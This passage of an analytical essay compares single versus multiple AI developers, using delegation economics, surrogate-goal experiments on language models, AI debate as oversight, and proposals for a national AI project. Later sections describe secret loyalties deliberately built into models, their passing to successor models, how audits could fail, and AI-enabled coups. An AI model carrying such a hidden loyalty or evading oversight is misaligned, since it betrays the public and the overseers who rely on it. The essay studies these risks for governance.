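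So a single owner may still give its agents goals that it does not hold. It has to do something like this if each manager can see only one firm's accounts, because if each manager maximised their own firm's profit, the two firms would earn only 18 in total.

Customers fare worst under the owner's best result, since they now pay 8.5. The owner has no reason in this example to keep two firms, because either one could make all 4.5 units at the same cost. A developer would therefore need a reason from outside this model to maintain several systems that can restrain one another.

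### Why rivals must see the goal and expect it to last

Strategic delegation works by changing what the rival does, so the rival has to know about it. Suppose the first owner sets α at 0.4375 in secret. The rival's manager expects the first firm to make 3 units and also makes 3. The first firm's aggressive manager makes 4.125, the price falls to 5.875, and the firm earns 7.73, less than the 9 it would have earned with an ordinary manager.

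The goal must also be hard to change. Once the rival has cut its output to 2.25, the first owner would like to switch the manager back to maximising profit. The manager would then make 3.375 units, and the firm would earn 11.39 instead of 10.125. But a rival that expects a secret switch will not cut its output that far, so the first firm loses its advantage.

Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts. They argue that contracts change rarely, so managers who compete repeatedly would eventually learn them, and that each owner wants others to know its manager's incentives. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether contracts that rivals cannot see could serve the same purpose. They cannot under ideal conditions, but Katz found exceptions when those conditions fail. *Unobserved Delegation* also describes situations in which hidden delegation helps, depending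 partly on whether the players meet repeatedly and how likely others are to find out.

Fershtman and Judd argue that owners do not know future demand or costs when they write a manager's contract, so they want a manager who can react to events. An owner therefore gives the manager a goal rather than an order to make a fixed number of units. Developers have a similar reason to train systems towards goals instead of listing every action in advance.

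The direction of the result depends on how the firms compete. Suppose they sell slightly different products and each manager sets a price. Each firm's sales are 10 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and a unit still costs 4. Two managers who maximise profit both charge 6, and each firm earns 8. If one manager raises the price by 1, the other responds by raising it by 0.25, which helps the first firm. Both owners therefore want managers who keep prices high. They set α at about 1.07, the price rises to 6.18, and each firm earns 8.33. A single owner of both firms would set α at 1.375, which would raise the price to 7 and each firm's profit to 9.

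When firms choose quantities, strategic delegation makes them compete harder and lowers both owners' profits. When they choose prices, it makes their managers compete less aggressively and moves the owners about a third of the way to what a single owner would achieve. So whether a developer with rivals would want more aggressive agents depends partly on whether those rivals would back down or respond in kind.

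### People and their AI agents

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) model people who delegate to AI agents that then have to deal with one another. They distinguish failures of control, in which an agent does not do what its principal (the person it works for) wants, from failures of cooperation, in which the agents work badly together. Either kind of failure can come from poor alignment or a lack of capability.

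Sourbut and colleagues give an example in which two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both take the motorway, congestion reduces its value to 3 each. The motorway is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and average 3. If they took different roads, they would average 4. They prove that even two perfectly controlled, perfectly rational agents can lose almost all the value available to their principals. A single owner of both cars could tell them to maximise the total, and they would take different roads.

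In simulations with small random games, the principals did better when the agents were more aligned with their principals, more aligned with one another, more capable individually, or better able to cooperate. Alignment mattered more than capability in the example the paper shows.

Agents that are perfectly capable, cooperate perfectly and each share their own principal's preferences are guaranteed only to reach an outcome where no principal could gain without another losing. When the principals want different things, maximizing their total welfare also requires the agents to give each principal's interests the right weight. If they give one agent's goal too much weight, its principal gets too much. A single developer could set these weights consistently, but it would also be deciding whose interests count.

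Sourbut and colleagues assume one agent per principal and do not analyse how principals respond to one another's choice of agent. Their model is therefore little help in judging whether rival developers would deliberately misalign their agents, or how one developer should choose goals for several agents. But in the example of firms that set prices, both managers put slightly too much weight on profit and both owners gain, which shows that some misalignment between principal and agent need not be harmful.

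### Treating a harmless clash as a war

An assigned goal can also make conflict less damaging without changing who wins. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each sends a representative, who can demand the desert or give way. If both countries send armies and both representatives demand the desert, there is a war.

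| | Second country demands | Second country gives way |
|---|---|---|
| First country demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| First country gives way | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country that came without an army would risk invasion, so by default both bring one. Suppose instead that the countries tell their representatives to come unarmed but to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. The representatives face the same payoff table as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, no war follows, and each country actually receives 1 instead of −3. All other outcomes are worth the same as before.

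This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves no party worse off however the representatives would have played. The countries do not need to agree on who deserves the desert or predict what their representatives will do. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, for example, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The instructions must be public and binding, and each country's instruction must depend on the other's. Otherwise, one country could tell its representative to come unarmed and the other could send an army.

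Here the representatives have a goal their countries do not share, because they dread a clash that does not harm their countries. Unlike the aggressive managers, they gain nothing at the other side's expense.

Rivals still have to agree on which improvement to adopt. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) have players commit to an action and a payment for each combination of symbols, then choose between the symbols. In one version of Chicken, a game where each of two players hopes the other will swerve, this raises one player's payoffs of −9, 1 and 3 to −6, 2 and 3.6. That player's best payoff stays at 6, and the other player loses nothing. In tests on 50,000 random games of each size, payments made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. They also tended to make agreement harder, because the players could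 argue about how to divide the gains.

A single developer can avoid that negotiation. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, consider one principal who decides which game a group of agents will play. The principal may be unable to predict how the agents would play either game, but the choice is easy if the games have the same structure and the principal prefers every outcome of one to the matching outcome of the other. Finding such improvements is computationally hard in general, though there is an efficient method under some natural assumptions about how agents play. A developer could use this approach to keep its systems' goals opposed while making any conflict between them less destructive. However, the game the principal prefers may not be better for anyone else.

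A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an agent to draw threats away from what its principal cares about. Suppose that Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's agent gives up a market. If the agent cares as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements, she can threaten to burn the money instead. Her chance of getting her way is the same, but Bob loses nothing if she carries out the threat. Language models can already carry out a simple version of this.

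Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested this in 101 scenarios with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. They wanted each model to give in to threats to burn money exactly as often as it had given in to ordinary threats. Telling the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 worked best, and a method that used three separate requests to the model did nearly as well. The first request checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat, the second translates that threat into an ordinary one, and the third asks for a response to the translation without revealing that the original threat was harmless.

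As with the sales-minded manager, the goal has to be credible, because Alice will not switch to the harmless threat unless she believes that Bob's agent really cares about it. If the agent cares equally about both threats, she still has no reason to choose the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, suggests in a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements that the agent should be made to care slightly more about the harmless threat.

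The agenda also warns that a party which expects little harm from conflict may demand more. Others might then refuse to take part unless they could verify that its demands had not changed. Surrogate goals may work only if developers install them before their systems make any other bargaining commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies a weaker kind of assurance, promises that others can check afterwards.

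Some safety rules could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda gives the example of a developer that forbids its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war left nobody to ask, the AI could not adopt the goal. The agenda proposes an exception for this case, but the AI would have to judge when the exception applied, which could be dangerous if its judgement was poor. A developer that installed the surrogate goal before release would not need the exception.

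### Opposed goals for systems that check one another

A developer without rivals may still want some of its systems to have opposed goals. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people judging them. Two models argue for different answers to a question, each tries to expose the flaws in the other's argument, and a person decides which one wins. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly, which would make honesty the best way to win.

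In a simple experiment with images of handwritten digits, a judging program that saw six random pixels named the right digit 59% of the time. When two opposed programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge was right 89% of the time.

One debater gains exactly what the other loses, so the two cannot both have the developer's goal. Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment on a scale from 0, for an agent with exactly opposite preferences to its principal's, to 1, for an agent with identical ones. Under the version they use in their experiments, the scores of two exactly opposed agents with the same principal add up to at most 1. If one debater is perfectly aligned with the developer, the other scores 0. If winning has no connection with what the developer wants, each scores about 0.29.

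The pair may still be useful despite these low scores. The developer wants a correct verdict, and two agents whose only goal is to win might together produce one, much as opposing lawyers can help a court. Each agent's alignment is then a poor guide to the quality of the result, which also depends on the judge and the rules of the debate.

Debate has not become a dependable safeguard. Engels and colleagues estimated that a weaker debater had only about even odds of successfully overseeing a system 400 points stronger. Two debaters from one developer may also share a false belief that neither challenges. Giving them opposed goals makes them look for each other's mistakes, but it does not supply information that both lack.

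Less extreme opposition may be enough for other kinds of checking. In Drexler's arrangement, a critic that valued only the number of faults it found in other systems' plans would object even to sound plans. The developer could penalise false alarms, just as an owner adjusts α. This would bring the critic's goal closer to the developer's without making the critic want the plan to succeed.

### Whether an assigned goal stays in its role

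The main danger is that a system keeps pursuing its assigned goal outside the task the developer meant the goal for. A debater might keep trying to persuade people who want a plain answer. A critic that has learned to defeat another system's plans might obstruct that system when the two should be working together.

The comparison with managers is too reassuring. Fershtman and Judd's managers want income and pursue sales only because the contract pays for them, so their behaviour changes when the contract does. Training changes the system itself, and the developer may not be able to tell whether it has taught a temporary role or a lasting goal. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) give several reasons why a supervisor cannot fully observe the agents below it. Each agent sees information that the supervisor does not,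 its parameters are hard to interpret, and its explanations may omit the reasoning that led to a decision. They argue that supervisors should use methods from economics, such as better monitoring and rewards tied to results. But a developer can reward only the results it can measure, and a lasting goal might affect behaviour only in situations the developer has not tested.

The experiment with surrogate goals offers some direct evidence. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 scenarios in which nobody was making a threat, but a model could stop someone from burning money. Ideally, the surrogate goal would not have affected these decisions. The table gives approximate changes in how often the models chose to save the money.

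| Method | Change outside threats |
|---|---|
| Three separate steps | 1 to 5 percentage points |
| Simple instruction, with reasoning | Just over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 |
| Simple instruction, without reasoning | More than 10 |

So the goal did leak, and fine-tuning was among the worst methods for side effects, though it was the best at producing the intended response to threats. The leak seems to have been fairly narrow, however, because fine-tuning had little or no effect on the model's scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, or on whether it agreed with statements about its values and personality.

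This somewhat supports the reply that playing a role need not create a lasting aim. The three-step method supports it more strongly, because the surrogate goal exists only in the program that passes messages between the steps. If that program finds no surrogate threat, the model receives the original message and responds as it always would.

It is unclear how far this would hold for more powerful systems. These models are several generations old, and the fine-tuning used only 69 scenarios. A developer that trained a debater over millions of contests might teach it a much more persistent goal. The content of the goal matters too, since a tendency to save banknotes from a fire is harmless, but a nine-point change in how often a system tries to mislead its user would be serious.

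A competing developer that wants to influence its rivals has to give its systems a goal that those rivals can see and that it cannot quietly remove, so it has to accept some of the danger of a lasting goal. A single developer whose systems only check one another does not need to convince a rival, so it can assign a role through instructions, limit it to one task and remove it afterwards. It would still have to convince the public that these roles were not a cover for something worse, such as a hidden loyalty to a few people.

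A developer that does train its debaters could make them argue each side equally often, so that the training favours no conclusion. The debaters would still learn the goal of winning, which could carry over into other work.

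## The proposal for a single national AI project

The single developer has so far been mostly hypothetical, but several people have proposed creating one by bringing America's leading AI companies into a single government project. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the companies would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), that Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and that a coalition of democracies would form. His main reason was that he thought no startup could defend itself against the spying it would face. Later that year, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI before anyone else. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a stronger claim about espionage than Aschenbrenner did, saying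 that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

The government might not have to buy the companies. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the Defense Production Act may let the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control who gets essential materials and services. If the project took all the computing power needed to train a frontier model, nobody else could train one, even though the companies would legally remain private.

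Some AI company leaders who might lose their companies are sympathetic to the idea. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reported that Sam Altman said in early 2026 he had long thought it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path.

In December 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought compared having one Western AI project with having several. They didn't specify how many systems a single project would build.

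### The race with China

A merger would end the race between American companies, but Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit might be smaller than it seems. Teams inside the project could still race one another, regulation could restrain the companies without a merger, and competition sometimes rewards safety.

The race with China depends largely on the size of the American lead, because a country far ahead can pause without being overtaken. Pooling all the American chips might speed up the project early on and give it more time to slow down later, when its systems became dangerous. But China could pool its chips too. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75% in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15%. If three developers in each country shared these clusters equally, each American developer would have five times as much computing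 power as each Chinese one. If only the Americans merged, their project would have fifteen times as much as its largest rival, but if the Chinese merged as well, the ratio would return to five.

A merged project might also be slower, because it would have more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. China might try to hold it back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. And a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause it. The difficulty of pausing is probably the most serious objection, since a longer lead makes people safer only if the project uses it to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that the race with China would intensify.

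### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights (its parameters) can run the model. One project would have fewer security systems to defend than several companies, more money to defend them with, and probably access to the government's best protection. But it would be a more attractive target, so spies might attack it earlier and with greater effort.

These effects could easily cancel out. Suppose that three companies each face two serious attacks a year and each attack has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Now suppose that a merged project cuts the success rate to 2% but attracts 15 attacks. The chance is then 1 − 0.98¹⁵, also 26%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that even if a merged project had better security, we couldn't tell whether it would be safer from attack without estimating how attackers would respond.

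Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to protect better against theft by weaker groups, such as terrorists, than by China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying. They also see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves, though they admit they are not security experts. A merger would not remove spies already inside the companies. If the claim about Chinese penetration is correct, the project would inherit those spies along with the rest of the staff, and they would be better placed to steal the other companies' secrets.

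### Power over every system

The main argument against a merger is that it would concentrate power. The project would have the resources of all the former competitors and no rival with the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government. Hadshar and Davidson point out that there is only one president, so the White House can involve itself more closely in each project when there are fewer of them.

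*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a few people could use such a position to take over a country. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. AI could replace them. By 2030, the largest AI company might have the computing power for 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI became as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers. The people who controlled these workers could make them openly loyal to one leader, and could keep the most dangerous abilities, such as hacking and weapons design, for themselves.

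The third danger is a secret loyalty. Summarizing work by Kwon and colleagues, Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines it as an undisclosed orientation to advance a particular person's or group's interests, deliberately given to a model. In a simple case, a phrase triggers one preset action. In the most flexible case, the model continually judges for itself when and how to help that person or group.

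In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to secretly build a flexible loyalty into a prominent model, because the work would require many people. They expected this to become easier once AI systems did most of the research. A chief executive could then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation would pass the loyalty to its successors, until some of them controlled military robots or government offices.

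A balance of capability would not prevent AI systems from being secretly loyal to one person. Three systems could be equally strong, have different designs and criticise one another's work, yet all serve the same person when it mattered. Davidson and colleagues mention that the same secretly loyal AI researchers could design a wide variety of systems. Variety helps against accidental flaws, but a developer can deliberately put the same flaw into every design.

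Outsiders would also be less likely to find secret loyalties in a single project's AI systems. If that project were far ahead, nobody else would understand the latest ways to create or detect secret loyalties, and any AI system it used for an audit might itself be compromised. Several developers of similar ability could use their systems to monitor one another's in important jobs. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, but add that this fails if the suppliers all build on models from one project.

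Having more developers also means more people might attempt a takeover. If the leaders of each developer have a 5% chance of secretly corrupting its systems, and act independently, the chance that at least one of three developers does so is 14%. The chance that all three do is about one in 8,000, and even then their systems would serve different people. Several developers are therefore safer if the honest ones can stop a corrupt one. This comparison somewhat understates their advantage, because a single project with no rivals watching it would probably be more tempting to corrupt.

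Even so, having several developers does not guarantee a balance. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone will produce three years of progress, at the recent pace, in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research. In that case, a company four months ahead would have roughly the advantage that ChatGPT had over GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years.

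Competition does not automatically expose secret loyalties either. Customers can avoid a model whose published rules favour its maker, but they can't avoid a bias they don't know about. Kwon and colleagues conclude in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that secret loyalties need technical solutions. A secret loyalty always serves someone in particular, so investigators at least have something definite to look for. Rival developers could help them search, but only with access to one another's models.

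### The order against Fable 5

The US government showed in June 2026 how much power it already has over separate developers. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring US permission before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The rule applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company switched both models off for all customers the same day to be sure of complying. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

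The government acted after a trusted partner reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that CNN learned the partner was Amazon. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed exposed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

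On 26 June, the government eased the restrictions on Mythos for selected organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration approved.

Supporters and opponents of a merger can both cite this episode. The government stopped two models within hours without owning any part of the company, so it may not need a single project to keep dangerous systems away from foreigners. But it acted through a private letter, based on evidence the public could not examine. It mattered that there were several developers. Anthropic's customers could turn to its older models or to another company, and Anthropic could publish its objections. If one government project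 had built every frontier model, a similar order could have left its customers with no alternative, and the project's managers could hardly have publicly opposed their own employer.

### Safeguards the project could drop

Hadshar and Davidson consider several ways to limit a single project's power. Private companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them. Outsiders could examine its systems and risk assessments. The law could forbid the project from earning money, buying advertisements, investing in the media or lobbying politicians. They object that a project with enormous power could later ignore all of these limits, and they had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem.

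Market access looks the easiest to withdraw. The project could withhold new models on security grounds or release them a year late. The events of 12 June show how quickly a government can cut off a product with hundreds of millions of users when it cites national security.

Outside inspectors are harder to dismiss quietly, especially if they report to more than one authority. Davidson and colleagues want legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee any central project, and suggest that the legislature's approval be required to appoint or remove its leaders. These checks would protect people better against a corrupt director than against a president whose party controlled the legislature. The inspectors would also need to understand the systems, and most people with that knowledge would probably work for the project.

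Legal limits have the advantage that some violations are easy to see. A court can tell whether a project has bought a television station, but it would have much more trouble discovering that the project had used its AI to plan a campaign for a friendly politician. A court's judgment also matters only if police officers and other officials enforce it, which is less certain if AI systems from the same project do the work of those officers and officials.

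Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but think safeguards would still reduce the danger substantially. Nobody inside the project could cancel government oversight on their own. People might defend a safeguard that they understood and that had worked well. Leaders who began with no plan to seize power might never form one without a clear opportunity. This last argument is quite persuasive when applied to ordinary ambitious people, but much weaker when applied to someone who joined the project in order to control it.

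Until the project has an overwhelming advantage, Congress could still cut its budget and the project's staff could still resign in protest. After that, only safeguards that work without the project's consent would be of much use. A rule that several independent people must approve each large training run is stronger if the run cannot technically start without their approval than if the director has only promised to ask for it. Davidson and colleagues likewise want security that even senior executives cannot bypass, so that no one person can access a version of the model that lacks safeguards.

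Competing companies can also break their promises, but they risk losing customers to rivals if they do. A single project would not face that risk, so its safeguards would have to be much better designed to give the same protection.

### A tentative verdict against merging

Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad on balance, because the concentration of power would be extreme and the benefits fairly small. They expect regulation to limit the worst of the race between American companies and the government to secure several projects adequately. They also think that getting a good version of either arrangement rather than a bad one matters more than the choice between one project and several.

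They list several ways they could be wrong:

- Only a single project may be able to protect its weights well enough.
- Regulation may fail to restrain competing American companies.
- China may be unable to speed up much in response, perhaps because it lacks chips.
- Someone may design safeguards that a single project could not drop.
- A takeover by AI, or the spread of catastrophic technology, may be a bigger danger than a takeover by people.
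- An excellent single project may become politically possible, or every achievable version with several projects may be bad.
- Centralisation may turn out to be inevitable, which would make the comparison pointless.

Much of the disagreement about a merger probably comes from different estimates of how much it could reduce the risk of catastrophe. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, so a merger could reduce it by less than ten percentage points. In Gan's race model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% with three competing labs, and a single owner could reduce it to 6%. A reader who believed Gan's figures could accept a large increase in the risk of a coup and still favour the merger. However, the single owner in Gan's model has no rivals, whereas an American project would still face China.

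Events since the note appeared have not shown whether regulation can restrain a race between American companies. Anthropic delayed its next training run voluntarily, and the order against Fable followed no established procedure.

### Whether one project is inevitable

Some supporters argue that the government will centralise AI development sooner or later, so it would be better to design a good project now. Hadshar and Davidson agree that planning would be wise if centralisation were certain, but they think the usual reasons for certainty are weak.

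The rising cost of training suggests there will be fewer developers, though not necessarily only one. Suppose training a frontier model costs $10 billion and customers will spend $24 billion in total. Two developers that split the market evenly would each make $2 billion, while three would each lose $2 billion. But competition usually lowers prices, and if total spending fell below $20 billion, even two developers would both lose money. However, antitrust law discourages monopolies, and competition may produce enough innovation to justify the extra cost.

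A second argument is that the first developer to automate its research will leave the others so far behind that it becomes the only one that matters. Hadshar and Davidson are very worried about this, but believe that outside oversight and required sharing could make such a lead unlikely. They also see many ways for a government to work closely with the companies without merging them, such as defence contracts and partnerships.

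History gives some support to this view. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that electricity, steel and computing are all essential to modern armies, yet the government remained a customer of mostly private producers. AI may be different because it could improve itself, which none of those technologies could do. A company with such an AI might become more powerful than the state, which was never likely for a steel company.

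The Manhattan Project is a poor model in other ways too. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas the value of AI grows gradually. An AI project would therefore have no obvious point at which it had succeeded and could return its powers. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* criticises comparing the Manhattan Project to the Genesis Mission, a government programme that uses AI for scientific research. The Manhattan Project built a government-owned bomb during a war that Congress had declared, while the Genesis Mission is a peacetime programme that relies on private partners, on commercial terms still to be settled.

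In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds one part of the nuclear comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and many Americans are uncomfortable with this. The heads of AI companies also make decisions alone, and these could eventually harm millions of people. Merging the companies would not solve that problem by itself, since it could replace several powerful executives with one even more powerful official.

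### Public ownership without a merger

By December 2026, no government had merged the leading companies, and the political debate had largely turned to ownership. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of each large AI company. His bill would give the government voting shares and equal representation on each board, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. Dolan reports in *Automatic for the people?* that President Trump also showed interest in government stakes and spoke of a partnership with the American public. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation usually begins with shares, subsidies, government contracts and export controls rather than a seizure, and that in this sense it has already begun.

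Ackerman goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of oligarchs. When readers took this as a call for a bailout, he answered in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he meant taking the companies without rescuing their owners. He is also alarmed that AI is becoming part of the security state. Nationalisation would transfer the companies from billionaires to the government that runs that state, so whether it eased or worsened this problem would depend on who supervised them.

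Several companies could remain separate developers under public ownership. With half the votes and half the board seats at each company, the government could block decisions but could not impose them alone, and the companies might go on training their models separately. If the government used its votes to give them all the same goals or release dates, however, they would in practice be one developer with several brands. A hidden instruction from the common owner could then reach every frontier system.

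R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, opposes both full and partial government ownership. Thierer expects officials to choose favourites, companies to compete for political favour instead of customers, and innovation to suffer. He also fears that a government with influence over AI models would use it to control speech. As evidence that even a small stake brings influence, he notes that the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

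Thierer's strongest argument is about speech, because it applies even if the government runs the companies efficiently. His argument about innovation will not persuade people who want AI development to slow down. He also treats very different proposals alike. A small non-voting stake, one of the options Kalash describes, would give the public a share of the profits but much less control than Sanders's plan would.

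### International projects

If the main danger is that one government or one director controls every system, several governments could share control instead. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this, though it describes most of its contents as work in progress, with no plans to continue them. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) focuses on Intelsat, an international organisation that governments created to own a global satellite communications system. It argues that Intelsat is a closer precedent than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

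*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after the order against Fable, considers a project that would deliberately exclude the United States. American officials had cut off the rest of the world as a side effect of a domestic decision, and Leicht argues that allies who find this intolerable would need their own frontier system. The most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea invited later. Leicht is unsure the project could work and concedes that readers may take the plan as proof that it couldn't. Europe has no frontier lab and too little computing power, and the United States could tempt members to leave with data centres and exemptions from export controls. To prevent this, members would have to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in a form they could not easily withdraw.

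| Proposal | Who would hold control | Number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| American national project | US government | Merges the American companies into one |
| Half of each company in public hands | Government and private owners jointly | Unchanged, unless the government makes the companies act together |
| Organisation modelled on Intelsat | Member governments | One, if all the leading countries join and stop their own projects |
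| Leicht's coalition | EU, Canada, Australia and later members | Adds one |

Merging the American developers into one project could lead to more developers elsewhere. If allies had to depend on a single project under the White House, more of them might fund an alternative, and each would be another competitor in the race.

A shared project would also need rules about who could give its systems orders. Its director could try to install a secret loyalty, just as the head of a national project could. But each member government would have a strong reason to check the systems for secret loyalty to another member, and inspectors from rival states might be harder to corrupt than officials who all answer to one president. The inspectors would need enough access to the models and training data to detect a secret loyalty, and governments that feared leaks might refuse to give one another that access.
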